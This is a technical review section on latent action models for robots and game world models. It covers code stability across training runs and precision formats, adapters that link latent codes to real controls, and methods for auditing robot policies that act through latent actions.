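Different actions often have the same result, as with the blocked moves in Crafter. Ki and colleagues point out that in robotics, merging such actions can discard a difference that matters, if the quality of an action depends on more than its outcome. If a robot can close a cupboard gently or slam it, and the two frames look the same either way, the latent action doesn't show which it did.

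Effects also change abruptly. A character walking near an enemy may go back to the start of the level if it moves one pixel closer and touches the enemy. Genie's training video came from many different games, with no gradual transition between their graphics. In footage of experts, "jump" and "walk left" may never both occur from the same frame.

The mismatch is even greater for robots. Both theorems assume a limited number of separate actions, like the buttons on a controller, but an arm can move in any direction and by any amount. A codebook has to divide this continuous range somewhere, and the toy arm shows that several divisions may be equally good. The theorems give sufficient conditions, so two runs could still agree when those conditions aren't met, and it takes an experiment to find out whether they do.

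### Two training runs of Moto

Teams that train a latent action model more than once usually compare the scores. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) reports three runs of LAOM, the modified version of LAPO, on each of four simulated bodies. Across runs, the error in recovering the true action had a standard deviation of under 1 per cent of its mean for the humanoid and 17 per cent for the walker. The humanoid runs could still have learned different latent actions, since remixed or regrouped ones could give the same error.

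Jadhav (2026), in *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions*, compared the groups directly. He used the latent action model of Moto, the robotics system that describes each change with eight tokens from a codebook of 128. He trained the model twice on the same robot video with different random seeds, then ran both versions on 1,280 clips, which gave 10,240 tokens from each version.

The ARI was 0.001. Pairing the tokens at random gave 0.0000, with a standard deviation of 0.0001, so the runs agreed only slightly more than chance. After the best one-to-one renumbering of the codes, they agreed on 4.1 per cent of tokens, compared with 3.9 per cent for random pairing. This chance level is well above 1 in 128 because the renumbering maximises agreement even when the tokens are paired at random. Both versions predicted frames well, with mean squared errors of 0.008 and 0.011.

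The comparison covers only one pair of runs of one model. One run had trained for 150,000 steps and the other for 99,000, and the shorter run had also moved between two types of graphics processor (GPU). Jadhav plans to compare runs of equal length. Comparing the longer run with its own earlier checkpoint would show how much the groups shift during the last third of training.

Jadhav also warns that disagreement between single tokens doesn't show that the full sets of eight tokens carry unrelated information. The comparison seems to match tokens by position, but training doesn't determine which position encodes what. If one run encodes the arm's direction in the first token and the other in the fifth, a comparison by position misses this. The result is strong evidence against reusing a dictionary of single Moto tokens after retraining, but weaker evidence that the two models encode movement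 in unrelated ways.

### The same model at a different precision

Codes can change even without retraining if the model runs at a different numerical precision. The format fp32 keeps about seven significant digits, while bf16 keeps two or three to save memory and time. TF32 falls between them. Jadhav ran Moto's released model on identical inputs in each format and counted how many tokens kept their code.

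| Comparison | Same code |
|---|---|
| Released model, fp32 and TF32 | 79% |
| Released model, fp32 and bf16 | 26% |
| Untrained model, fp32 and bf16 | 98% |
| Two models trained for 200 steps, one in fp32 and one in bf16 | 46% |

Switching to bf16 reassigned 74 per cent of the released model's tokens. The two models in the last row started with the same weights, saw the same video in the same order, and had almost equal losses of 0.145 and 0.147. Changing the type of GPU also changed between 2.5 and 8 per cent of the codes for robot frames.

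Rounding to the nearest codebook entry makes this possible. If two entries lie at 0 and 1, the boundary between them is at 0.5. An error of 0.01 can move an output of 0.495 across the boundary, but not an output of 0.3. Because the untrained model was much more stable, Jadhav concludes that training places many outputs close to boundaries. Another possible explanation is that the untrained model gave nearly every input the same few codes.

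A changed code matters little if the new code has almost the same effect as the old one. To check, Jadhav gave Moto's released policy 256 pairs of frames and the instruction to push a block to the left. Unlike LAPA, Moto still uses codes to produce movements after training. Switching the policy from fp32 to bf16 changed 74 per cent of its codes and shifted the arm movements it predicted by 60 per cent of their average size. Replacing the codes with random ones shifted the movements by 133 per cent, so the switch had nearly half the effect of random codes. Part of that effect may come from bf16 altering the network that turns codes into movements. Changing the codes while keeping that network in fp32 would separate the two causes. The test covered one instruction, and no robot carried out the movements.

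### Choosing the groups with brain recordings

If many groupings predict video about equally well, developers can add a preference for one of them. Jadhav based his preference on activity in the ventral premotor cortex, a brain region that helps control purposeful hand movements. Other researchers had recorded neurons there while a macaque drew shapes. The recordings show how similar the brain's responses were for every pair of shapes.

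Jadhav turned the monkey's strokes into short videos and fed them to Moto's latent action model between batches of robot video. An extra loss trained the model to use similar codes for shapes that had produced similar brain responses. He kept five shapes (a circle and an L in four orientations) out of this training and tested whether the model's similarities between them matched the brain's. He scored the match with a rank correlation, where 1 means the ten pairs of shapes have the same order of similarity in the model and the brain.

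| Model or measure | Match with brain, new shapes | Frame prediction error, relative to no target |
|---|---|---|
| Trained towards brain recordings | 0.52 | 1.76 |
| Trained towards recordings with shuffled shape labels | 0.41 | 1.46 |
| No target, two runs | 0.24 and 0.26 | 0.88 and 1.13 |
| Moto's released model | 0.20 | not given |
| Trained towards a random target | −0.03 | 1.44 |
| Trained towards descriptions of the shapes in words | −0.06 | 1.35 |
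| Trained towards measures of pen movement | −0.17 | 2.05 |
| Initial direction of the pen, no training | 0.65 | none |

Training towards the recordings more than doubled the match with the brain. The shuffled control, which should have removed the link between shapes and responses, still scored 0.41. Its training target accidentally included responses to some of the five test shapes, so its score is hard to interpret. The gap of 0.11 is only slightly larger than its standard error, and Jadhav treats it as unresolved.

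The pen's initial direction matched the brain recordings better than any of the trained models did. The recordings stop 0.2 seconds after each stroke begins, while a typical stroke lasts 0.8 to 1 second, so they mostly reflect how a stroke starts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the brain data supplied anything beyond the pen's initial direction. Using the brain data as a training target also made frame prediction worse, and the model used only 44 of its 128 codes on robot clips, compared with 126 for a model without a target.

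An interpreter needs to know whether two runs trained towards the same recordings would group robot movements alike, and Jadhav has not tested this. He reports one run for each target, and he measured the match only on the monkey's drawings. A shared target might make dictionaries reusable, but there is no evidence yet that this one does. He has also planned a test of whether the brain-trained model helps a robot and fixed the rules for judging it in advance, but he has not yet reported the results.

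### Working with more than one run

Repeating a training run takes a lot of compute. Each of Jadhav's runs without a target took about 330 hours on a powerful GPU. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a large comparison of ways to turn recorded robot actions into tokens, trained each version of its tokenizer only once so that it could cover more designs.

Results from too few runs can be misleading, though. Wen and colleagues found that adding their displacement loss raised the robot's success rate by an average of about four percentage points over 13 seeds. When they recalculated the effect for every possible choice of three seeds, it ranged from −2.6 to +10.1 points. Three runs may therefore be too few to measure a small disagreement between groupings, even if they are enough to detect a large one.

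Some precautions follow for anyone who compiles a dictionary of latent actions:

- Store the exact weights and codebook with the dictionary, and record the numerical precision, software version and type of GPU. A dictionary made in fp32 may be wrong for the same model in bf16.
- Run the model again at the precision it will use in practice, and mark the codes that change. For each clip, compare the distances to the nearest and second-nearest codebook entries. If they are almost equal, the clip is a poor example of its code.
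- Train with several seeds, for the same number of steps and on the same hardware, and run every version on the same new clips.
- Compare groups with the ARI instead of comparing code numbers. Include a random pairing to show the chance level, and two checkpoints of one run to show how much the groups move during training.
- If each latent action has several tokens, compare whole latent actions as well. For each clip, find the clips with the most similar latent actions in each run, and count how many appear in both lists.

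For continuous latent actions, an interpreter can use half of the recordings to fit linear maps between the two runs, one each way, and test them on the rest. If both maps predict well, the runs encode mostly the same information in different linear combinations, and the maps can translate a named direction in one model into the matching direction in the other. If only nonlinear maps work, the information may be the same, but a named direction in one model may have no simple counterpart in the other. If the first run's latent actions predict the second's but not the reverse, the first run's probably contain information that the second's lack.

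An average score can hide a few stable codes among many unstable ones, so it helps to check each code separately. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) trained several feature dictionaries for the same language model with different seeds and looked for groups of related words in each. The full groups varied between runs, but when two runs agreed on a word, another run found it about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for unrelated groups. An interpreter of latent actions could likewise keep the clips that several runs group together, name the movement they share, and find which code covers those clips in each new model.

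## Linking latent actions to known controls

Some footage comes with a record of the controls, and even a few minutes of it can give latent actions familiar names. The usual tool is an adapter, which can run in either direction:

- **Latent to real, a = D(z).** A policy trained on unlabelled video chooses latent actions, but a robot needs motor commands and a game needs key presses. The adapter translates each choice.
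- **Real to latent, z = A(a).** A world model accepts only latent actions, but a player wants to use the arrow keys, and a planner wants to know what happens if the arm moves 5 centimetres left. The adapter supplies a latent action for each familiar control.

The map from latent actions to known controls and the map from controls to latent actions are not always inverses. In BigFish, LAPO learns four clusters of latent actions for each true action, and all four translate easily to the same key. But an adapter that maps from keys to latent actions by averaging the clusters may produce a latent action that belongs to none of them.

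### Genie's adapter for CoinRun

The adapter in the CoinRun test by Bruce and colleagues was only a dictionary from latent codes to real actions. The team filled it using a small set of expert steps with known actions. Genie's inverse model assigned a code to each step, and the dictionary listed the expert's real action under that code. During play, the policy that imitated the expert's codes picked a code, and the system drew an action at random from that code's list.

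Suppose the list for code 3 contains 27 jumps and 3 moves to the right. The character will then jump nine times out of ten when the policy picks code 3. The system translates codes into key presses without using the picture, so if code 3 meant "jump" in half of the levels and "left" in the other half, it would press the wrong key half the time. With only 200 labelled examples, the system matched a policy trained on true actions, which is therefore evidence that the codes are stable within CoinRun.

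The test would not detect every error. Bruce and colleagues found that the policy trained on true actions did better when a tenth of its actions were random, so the game tolerates some wrong key presses. The test could also miss an error in a rare code. A code that the expert uses in 1 per cent of steps has about a 13 per cent chance of being absent from 200 randomly chosen examples, but a policy that imitates the same expert would rarely need it. Bruce and colleagues also did not compare the result with a policy trained directly on the 200 labelled examples, which would have shown how much the unlabelled video contributed.

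The result also does not show that the codes mean the same thing in other games. A code could mean "jump" throughout CoinRun and "left" throughout another game, and a separate dictionary for each game would still work perfectly. A stricter test would be to build the dictionary in one game and use it in another with the same controls.

The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes Genie's latent actions as independent for each training environment, so that a jump learned in a platform game can't transfer to a racing game. This claim seems too strong for platform games, which share one codebook. Bruce and colleagues show four codes producing left, right, jump and no movement from four different starting frames. But they did not test a racing game, and it isn't obvious what a jump should do in one.

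Adapters for robots often receive much more information. In *From Pixels to Tokens*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to predict latent actions, then fed its internal representation of them, along with image features and the robot's current state, to a network that outputs arm movements. Like a probe that receives the border colour in the white-dot example, such an adapter can succeed even if a latent action's meaning changes with the scene, so its success is not evidence that the meaning is stable. The same robot design succeeded in 93.1 per cent of trials on LIBERO even without latent-action training.

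### Reproductions of Genie

Genie's inverse model hasn't been released, so outsiders can't repeat the 200-example test exactly. Instead, they have rebuilt the small version of Genie that Bruce and colleagues described, a world model trained on recordings of random play in CoinRun.

Savov, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* that their version, GenieRedux, reproduced all seven of the game's actions. They gave it seven codes, but someone working with unfamiliar footage would not know to choose that number. Its predictions had roughly six times the squared error of those from a version that received the true actions (a PSNR of 25.5 decibels against 33.4).

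The latent actions may not cause the whole gap. In an earlier paper, *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration*, Kazemi, Savov and colleagues (2024) explain that GenieRedux adds each latent action to the frame tokens, whereas the version with true actions keeps the two side by side.

Mahajan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Jasmine*, found that how the latent action is combined with the frame tokens can greatly affect the generated video. When they followed Genie's published design exactly, adding the latent action to the tokens, the video deteriorated as play went on. The same happened in Jafar, an earlier reimplementation. Placing the latent action in front of the tokens fixed the problem. Bruce and colleagues, however, had found that adding it improved control. Mahajan and colleagues suspect the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in how to extend Genie's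 image-generation method to video.

The two Jasmine versions had similar losses, so the loss alone would not have shown which one was playable. Latent actions worked about as well as true ones in Jasmine, but not in GenieRedux. Kazemi and colleagues found that training the latent action model separately from the world model made the latent actions significantly worse, while Mahajan and colleagues found separate training competitive with training the two models together. All of these results concern generated video, so they neither confirm nor weaken the imitation result.

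### Steering a world model with robot commands

Garrido and colleagues used an adapter, which they call a controller, to steer their web-video world model with robot commands. They trained it to predict, from each real command, the latent action that the inverse model inferred for the same step. The training data came from DROID, which contains robot-arm recordings with a fixed camera, and RECON, which contains navigation recordings with a moving camera.

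When the controller received only the command, the arm in the generated DROID video stayed still. The latent actions describe movement relative to the camera, and DROID's cameras are in different places, so one command corresponds to several latent actions. Training with squared error pushes the controller towards their average. Suppose moving the arm left gives a latent action of −1 when filmed from behind and +1 when filmed from the front. If both views are equally common, the best prediction from the command alone is 0, which here means no movement.

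The team then also gave the controller the previous frame's features, and the arm moved correctly. So in this model, unlike in Genie's CoinRun test, a latent action's name has to specify the view as well as the movement, such as "arm moves left".

To test the controller further, the team used it for planning. The planner receives a picture of the present scene and one of the goal:

1. Draw 300 random sequences of three commands.
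2. Translate each command into a latent action and have the world model predict the result.
3. Keep the 10 sequences whose predicted results are closest to the goal.
4. Draw new sequences similar to those 10, and repeat for 15 rounds in total.

This procedure is for the robot arm, and the navigation procedure is simpler. The arm's planning error is the difference between the total planned movement and the total recorded movement, averaged over 64 clips. For navigation, the planning error is the relative pose error, which compares movement along the planned and recorded paths. The two prediction columns show the LPIPS error on DROID, first with latent actions inferred from the real video and then with latent actions from the controller.

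| Model | Prediction, inferred | Prediction, controller | Arm planning error (m) | Navigation planning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, tight | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Sparse, medium | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Sparse, loose | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Noisy, tight | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Noisy, medium | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Noisy, loose | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
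| Quantised, tight | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Quantised, loose | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, trained with real actions | – | – | 0.15 | – |
| Best V-JEPA 2 world model, trained with real actions | – | – | 0.05 | – |
| NoMaD, a navigation policy | – | – | – | 0.52 |
| NWM, a navigation world model trained with real actions | – | – | – | 0.35 |

The best latent action models outperformed NoMaD and V-JEPA 2-AC, which was trained similarly but with known actions. They did not match the strongest models trained with known actions. Adding unlabelled robot video to the training data narrowed the gap for the robot arm, with a lowest error of 0.06 metres.

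The tight noisy model is the worst at planning, although its controller looks best by prediction error, which is 0.13 with either source of latent actions. Its latent actions carry so little information that replacing them hardly affects the error, as in the cycle test. The loose sparse model's latent actions contain details that the command doesn't determine, so using the controller raises its prediction error from 0.09 to 0.14, but planning still works fairly well.

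These tests only required moving the arm to a position, so they don't show that the controller can specify a grasp or a release. The effects of its commands also depend on what is in view. When a clip began with the arm outside the picture, no command had any visible effect. Someone who tested the controls only from that frame might conclude that the latent actions do nothing.

### One latent action per key

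Olaf-World's adapter is a table with one latent action for each key. Each entry starts as the key's average latent action in labelled clips, like the prototypes that Jiang and colleagues compared between camera views. They then fine-tune the table together with a small set of weights added to the world model. They compare Olaf-World with AdaWorld and with direct conditioning, which feeds the real keys to the same video generator without latent-action training.

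The team measures control by estimating the camera's path from the generated and real videos and comparing the two paths. The table gives the errors in position and rotation. One labelled video is about a minute of play, and 50 are about two hours.

| Labelled videos | Method | First-person, position | First-person, rotation | Third-person, position | Third-person, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
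| 0 | Direct | 0.070 | 1.43 | 0.090 | 0.80 |
| 0 | AdaWorld | 0.047 | 1.08 | 0.072 | 0.61 |
| 0 | Olaf-World | 0.039 | 0.88 | 0.046 | 0.49 |
| 1 | Direct | 0.067 | 1.28 | 0.071 | 0.85 |
| 1 | AdaWorld | 0.032 | 0.64 | 0.053 | 0.47 |
| 1 | Olaf-World | 0.028 | 0.47 | 0.035 | 0.39 |
| 50 | Direct | 0.035 | 0.45 | 0.040 | 0.38 |
| 50 | AdaWorld | 0.026 | 0.38 | 0.039 | 0.34 |
| 50 | Olaf-World | 0.023 | 0.38 | 0.022 | 0.21 |

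With one minute of labelled play, Olaf-World follows the controls about as well as direct conditioning does with two hours. All three methods fine-tuned the same small number of added weights, and Jiang and colleagues expect direct conditioning to narrow the gap somewhat if it can fine-tune more.

The results without labelled videos are harder to interpret. Direct conditioning hasn't learned the keys, so it only continues the video. The other two methods have no labelled clips to average, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain what they put in the table instead.

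Olaf-World's advantage also shrinks in unfamiliar surroundings. The team took the models adapted on 50 first-person videos and tested them on 50 new starting pictures, including anime and oil paintings. The rotation error was 1.22 for Olaf-World, 1.23 for direct conditioning and 1.71 for AdaWorld. A key's entry in the table may therefore be reliable in the game that supplied the labels but much less reliable elsewhere.

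Fine-tuning also makes latent actions harder to name, because it changes both the table and how the world model responds to it. Good control after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the original average already meant "forward". An interpreter can check this by applying the averages before any fine-tuning.

A table of averages can also name some latent actions between its entries. Jiang and colleagues mixed the average for pressing nothing with the average for a key:

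z = (1 − α) E[nothing] + α E[key]

Raising α from 0 to 2 made the movement stronger in the same direction. The examples cover left, right and backward from one starting picture, so they only illustrate the effect. Still, they suggest that "half left" and "twice left" are meaningful in this model.

### Latent actions that no control reaches

An adapter can identify only the latent actions that correspond to the labelled controls. Garrido's world model can also represent a person walking into a room. No command to a robot arm has that effect, so the controller isn't trained to produce the latent actions for it. But anyone with the inverse model can infer those latent actions from a clip and use them in another scene.

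When the team did this with a room that already had someone in it, a second person came in. Under a tighter bottleneck, the original person started moving too. Under looser ones, the original person either disappeared or moved along with the newcomer once the two overlapped. If the source clip also showed someone standing still, the original person stayed still. A name such as "someone enters" would therefore leave out part of the effect. When Jiang and colleagues tried to transfer the arrival of a new character in Olaf-World, nobody entered and the background or camera drifted instead.

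To find out how much an adapter leaves unnamed, an interpreter can compare the latent actions in the labelled recordings with those in the footage they want to understand. With a codebook, this only takes counting. Here is an invented example with eight codes and 200 labelled steps:

| Code | Labelled steps | Real actions | Share of other footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 76 right, 4 jump | 35% |
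| 1 | 60 | 54 jump, 6 right | 20% |
| 2 | 30 | 28 left, 2 nothing | 15% |
| 3 | 25 | 24 nothing, 1 left | 10% |
| 4 | 5 | 3 jump, 2 right | 8% |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 0 | – | 12% |

Every labelled step has an entry in the dictionary, so the adapter looks complete to someone who checks only those recordings. Suppose the interpreter accepts a name for a code if it has at least 20 labelled steps and at least 90 per cent of those have the same label. Codes 0 to 3 pass, and they cover 80 per cent of the other footage. Code 4 needs more labelled examples. Codes 5 to 7 might represent controls that the player in the labelled recordings never used, or events that no key causes, such as an enemy appearing. Trying these codes in the world model would help to distinguish the two.

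Continuous latent actions rarely repeat exactly, so it makes more sense to compare their effects. For a latent action z and a starting frame s, the interpreter can search for the command a whose predicted result is most similar:

unexplained share = min over a of ‖F(s, z) − F(s, A(a, s))‖² / ‖F(s, z) − F(s, A(0, s))‖²

F is the world model, A is the controller and A(0, s) is its latent action for "stay still". A result of 0 means that some command has the same effect as the latent action z, and 1 means that no command comes closer than staying still. Suppose a latent action from a clip of an arm moving left differs from staying still by 4.0 in squared error, and from the best command by 0.4. Its unexplained share is 0.4 / 4.0 = 0.1, so "arm moves left" is a good name. For a clip of a person walking in, the errors might be 10.0 and 9.8, which gives 0.98.

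Labelled clips held out from the controller's training give a baseline score for changes that a command really did cause. If these clips typically score 0.3, the controller itself is imprecise, and a score of 0.3 elsewhere isn't evidence that the latent action lacks a matching command. The analysis should exclude latent actions that hardly change the picture, because dividing by a tiny number makes the ratio unstable.

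An intermediate score is a reason to check the generated video. If a robot arm moves left while someone walks in behind it, the robot command might explain only 40 per cent of the change. The label "arm moves left" would then describe only part of what the latent action does.

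## Auditing an agent that acts through latent actions

A robot policy built on latent actions turns pictures and an instruction into motor commands, and an auditor can inspect it at several points along the way. WALA, the robotics model by Liu and colleagues, has one of the simplest paths. If someone tells the robot to put some bread on a plate, a single decision goes like this:

1. A large vision-language model receives pictures from three cameras, the instruction and, where available, the state of the robot's joints.
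2. The model outputs 50 latent action tokens, one for each step of the coming movement.
3. An action decoder converts the tokens into 50 motor commands of 14 numbers each. Liu and colleagues train this decoder together with the rest of the policy.
4. The robot carries out the commands, and the cycle starts again with new pictures.

The first three steps take 0.07 seconds on a desktop graphics card. The inverse and forward models run only in training, where they help to shape the tokens. One loss compares the tokens with the inverse model's latent actions, and another measures how well the forward model can predict the future from the tokens. Both losses use copies of the tokens translated by two small networks, but the action decoder reads the originals. A dictionary of the inverse model's latent actions therefore may not describe the tokens that control the robot.

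### Designs that keep or drop the latent actions

After fine-tuning, LAPA no longer outputs latent actions that an auditor could inspect, because its developers replace the output layer that produced them with a new one for robot movements. Ye and colleagues also tried keeping the latent actions and decoding them, but the robot performed worse, probably because of the policy's size (7 billion parameters). An auditor who obtained the discarded layer couldn't simply reattach it, since fine-tuning also changes the language model that feeds it.

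*UniVLA* (2025) keeps predicting latent actions, and a separate decoder for each type of robot turns them into movements. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2024) train *Moto* to predict latent actions and robot movements together. During fine-tuning, they randomly block half of the attention links through which the movement outputs read the latent actions, so the trained robot can skip the latent actions to save time.

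| Design | Latent actions while the robot runs | Source of the motor commands |
|---|---|---|
| LAPA | None | A new output layer |
| UniVLA | Predicted | A decoder that reads the latent actions |
| Moto | Predicted or skipped | Outputs that can work with or without the latent actions |
| WALA | Predicted | A decoder that reads only the latent actions |

Keeping the latent actions after pretraining need not lower a robot's success rate. In their comparison of 41 design choices, Bu and colleagues tested 12 latent action models on three sets of robot tasks. The average success rate was 70.0 per cent when they dropped the latent actions after pretraining and 71.1 per cent when they kept them as an intermediate step. The intermediate step gave better results for 10 of the 12 models. Predicting latent actions and movements together gave almost the same average as the intermediate step.

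When Liu and colleagues let WALA's action decoder read everything in the vision-language model's last layer instead of only the latent action tokens, the success rate fell slightly, from 75.2 to 73.3 per cent. Restricting the decoder to the latent actions therefore did not reduce success in this test, and it leaves an auditor with a single channel to examine.

### What the latent actions reveal

A log of latent actions records what the policy selected before the robot moved. An auditor with a tested dictionary of these actions could use the log to see which kind of movement came next and to look for unusual sequences. Chen and colleagues found that Moto's pretrained policy gave different likelihoods to successful, failed and random robot movements, so a very unlikely sequence might be worth reviewing. However, this check could flag safe movements and miss common ones that break something.

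The log may also omit information that the action decoder used. In the design by Lin and colleagues, for example, the decoder reads hidden features, image features and the robot's state, not the code itself. The same code can therefore lead to different motor commands at different moments, and the log wouldn't show why.

Rounding to a codebook entry removes information too. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to recover robot movements from latent actions. An error of 1 is about as bad as always guessing the average. On the RoboDojo dataset, rounding raised the error from 0.42 to 0.54 for Moto and from 0.50 to 0.83 for UniVLA, whose codes also failed the LASR test. An auditor should log the unrounded values if the decoder has access to them.

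A probe can fail when the scene differs from those it was fitted on. In one test, probes fitted on tidy simulated tabletops were applied to the same tasks with clutter, new textures and different lighting. The error was 0.50 for WALA, 0.72 for UniVLA and 2.71 for Moto. A monitor that used the Moto probe to estimate the robot's movements would have been much less accurate than one that always guessed the average.

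Attention maps can also change with the model version. *UniVLA* shows its latent actions attending to the gripper and to objects such as an egg, but not to the background. Liu and colleagues found more scattered attention in a version they had fine-tuned on other robot video. An auditor therefore needs maps from the version the robot runs.

### Why a predicted frame is not proof

If the forward model is available, an auditor can feed it the policy's latent actions and see a preview of the movement. A preview of a hand reaching for a cup is much easier to understand than a list of tokens, but it can differ from what the robot does.

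The forward model and the action decoder may use different information from the same latent action. Suppose a latent action has two numbers, one for the arm's final position and one for its speed. A forward model that predicts only the final frame can ignore the speed, while the action decoder uses both. A gentle movement and a violent one to the same position would then look the same in the forward model's preview.

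Forward models also tend to predict the most common outcome. If most of the training video shows successful grasps, the preview may show a cup rising even when the gripper is about to miss it. Suppose a robot succeeds in 950 of 1,000 grasps and the forward model predicts success every time. Its previews would be right 95 per cent of the time but miss all 50 failures. To find this problem, an auditor has to compare previews with real outcomes separately for successes and failures.

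WALA's forward model predicts changes in visual features and depth maps instead of ordinary pictures, which further limits its previews. The depth values have no fixed scale in centimetres, so a preview can show a hand approaching a cup but not how much space will remain between them. The model predicts only four future moments, so a brief movement between two of them might not appear.

A bad preview doesn't prove that the policy made a bad decision. On RoboDojo, the forward model's depth error was 0.70 with a policy that had not trained against its predictions. Training the policy against those predictions and letting the forward model adjust to the policy cut the error to 0.34. An auditor who attaches a forward model to a finished policy might therefore see distorted previews because the model and policy don't match, even if the motor commands are sensible.

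### Replacing the latent actions

Before relying on previews, an auditor should check that they depend on the policy's latent actions. The forward model also receives the current scene and might predict a likely future from the scene alone. Liu and colleagues tested this with 240 clips, ten for each of 24 tasks, each from a different recording. They kept the scene fixed and replaced the policy's tokens with zeros, with tokens from another recording of the same task, or with tokens from a different task. The loss in the table combines errors in the predicted features and depth.

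| Tokens given to the forward model | Depth error | Loss | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.018 | 0.139 | – |
| Zeros | 0.402 | 0.391 | 181% |
| Same task, another recording | 0.465 | 0.404 | 190% |
| Different task | 0.639 | 0.484 | 248% |

The loss rose for all 240 clips when the team swapped in tokens from another recording, whether or not the task was the same. The forward model must therefore have used more than the identity of the task, since otherwise a swap within the same task would have done little harm. The additional information could include how far the task had progressed as well as the exact movement. In one example, replacing the tokens with zeros almost stopped the predicted motion, while swapped tokens produced changes in the wrong places.

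Liu and colleagues tested one trained model on recordings similar to its training data. They replaced the tokens only at the forward model's input, so the results don't show how the motor commands would change. In WALA, those commands must depend on the tokens because the action decoder has no other input. In a design like Lin and colleagues', the decoder could rely on the image features and the robot's state instead of the latent action.

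A matching test would replace the latent action at the action decoder's input and keep everything else the same. Write a(z, x) for the motor command that the decoder produces from latent action z and its other inputs x, and let z′ and x′ come from another recording. One suitable score would be

score = 1 − average ‖a(z′, x) − a(z′, x′)‖ / average ‖a(z, x) − a(z′, x′)‖

Suppose the original command moves the arm 4 centimetres right, the command from the other recording moves it 4 centimetres left, and the command after the swap moves it 2 centimetres left. The score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, so the command mostly follows the latent action. A decoder that ignores the latent action scores 0, and WALA's decoder would score 1 by design.

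The auditor should calculate the score separately for the arm and the gripper, use recordings from similar stages of a task, and run the new commands in a simulator. Jadhav's experiment with random codes in Moto was a simple version of this test.

Even a score of 1 doesn't show that the preview and the motor command agree. To test that, the auditor can swap in a latent action whose preview shows the arm moving left and check whether the command moves it left too. They can also search for changes to the latent action that alter the command but not the preview, which would show that the command depends on information missing from the preview.

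### Does it matter if nobody can read the latent actions?

People can't write useful safety rules about actions they can't name. A rule such as "never swing the arm near a person" has no obvious translation into a list of latent action codes. Even if someone identifies a code for closing the gripper, it may cover both safe and unsafe movements. If the robot uses that code 1,000 times and crushes the object in 10 of them, blocking the code would prevent the 10 accidents but also the 990 gentle closures.

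Retraining makes auditing harder still because a new training run can group movements into codes differently. Even a change in numerical precision can alter the codes. Logs recorded with last year's model may therefore be unreadable with this year's. An investigator looking for a pattern across several accidents would then have no consistent codes to compare.

However, the motor commands remain observable. Joint angles, speeds and gripper openings mean the same thing however the policy represents them. A separate program can stop an arm that moves too fast or leaves its permitted area, and a force sensor can stop the gripper before it crushes something. These checks work for all four designs, including LAPA, and still work after retraining if the robot and its command format stay the same. Many ordinary robot policies turn pictures into commands with no named steps in between, so removing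 the latent actions wouldn't by itself make a policy readable.

This reply seems convincing for limits on speed, position and force, but weaker where safety depends on the surroundings. Lowering an arm by 10 centimetres is harmless over an empty table and dangerous over someone's hand, yet the motor commands are the same, so the checking program needs its own way to detect people and objects. And an agent that chooses latent actions directly inside a generated world has no motor commands to check.

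Motor commands and latent actions both show little about the robot's longer-term task. WALA's tokens cover one short movement, so even a correct label for every token would not reveal that the robot was about to put medicine in the wrong drawer. An auditor looking for such mistakes needs a readable record of the task and its steps.

### Codes that people can read

Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal (2026), in *CoBoVLA*, keep such a record. Their robot policy uses discrete codes, but it learns the codes for movements from recorded robot commands instead of inferring them from video. It has three parts:

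1. A text encoder turns the instruction into a step code, which identifies the task. An instruction with two tasks gets two step codes.
2. A planner uses the step code, camera pictures and robot state to choose the next three action codes, each for a short movement.
3. An actor turns the action codes, pictures and robot state into motor commands. It never receives the instruction.

To learn the action codes, the team cuts each recording into segments that give it the shortest total description:

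length = Σ [movement error + cost of the codes + cost of the segment's duration]

Cutting too often requires many codes, while cutting too rarely leaves large errors in the reconstructed movement. Nobody labels the segments, but 87 per cent of gripper openings and closings fall within three control steps of a cut.

Since the recordings include the commands, the team could list the average movement and gripper state for each of the 32 main action codes. Code 7 moves the open gripper down, code 27 usually closes it and code 0 lifts the arm with the gripper closed. An auditor can therefore read a typical plan as approach, descend, grasp, lift, carry and place. Eight of the main codes move the arm only slightly. Two of these open the gripper, but the other six have no obvious function.

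The step codes were most useful for explaining failures. Arora and colleagues gave the policy 4,092 reworded instructions for ten simulated tasks and compared each step code with the correct one.

| Step code | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,459 | 91.0% |
| Correct, plus an unnecessary second step | 35 | 100% |
| Code of another task | 181 | 0% |
| Code of none of the ten tasks | 417 | 32.9% |

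When an instruction called the cabinet a "sideboard", the encoder usually chose the code for putting the bowl on a plate. This error was visible before the robot moved. In 175 of the 181 trials where the encoder chose another task's code, the planner followed that other task. The team attributed 461 of all the failures to the instruction encoder, 90 to the planner and 221 to how the robot executed the movement. An auditor could use such a breakdown to decide which part to fix.

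CoBoVLA succeeded in 91.4 per cent of trials with the standard instructions and 81.1 per cent with the reworded ones. The reported success rates of several larger models were 97 to 99 per cent with the standard wording, but only 46 to 76 per cent after rewording. CoBoVLA's main drawback is that its action codes require recordings with robot commands, so it can't learn them from unlabelled video, which is what makes latent actions attractive. The actor also sees the images, and it trained without the action codes a tenth of the time, so a readable code doesn't fully determine the motor command.

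*LexiconVLA* (Wei, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used more human work to prepare its data, which comprised 57,803 labelled segments from 69 simulated tasks and covered 18 types of action, such as approaching and grasping. A language model breaks an instruction into written steps, and an adapter selects codes for each step to guide an existing robot policy. With the strongest policy tested, success on eight tasks held out from policy training rose from 16.7 to 34.2 per cent, while success on familiar tasks fell from 89.8 to 87.5 per cent. With some weaker policies, the gain on the held-out tasks was under 2 percentage points.

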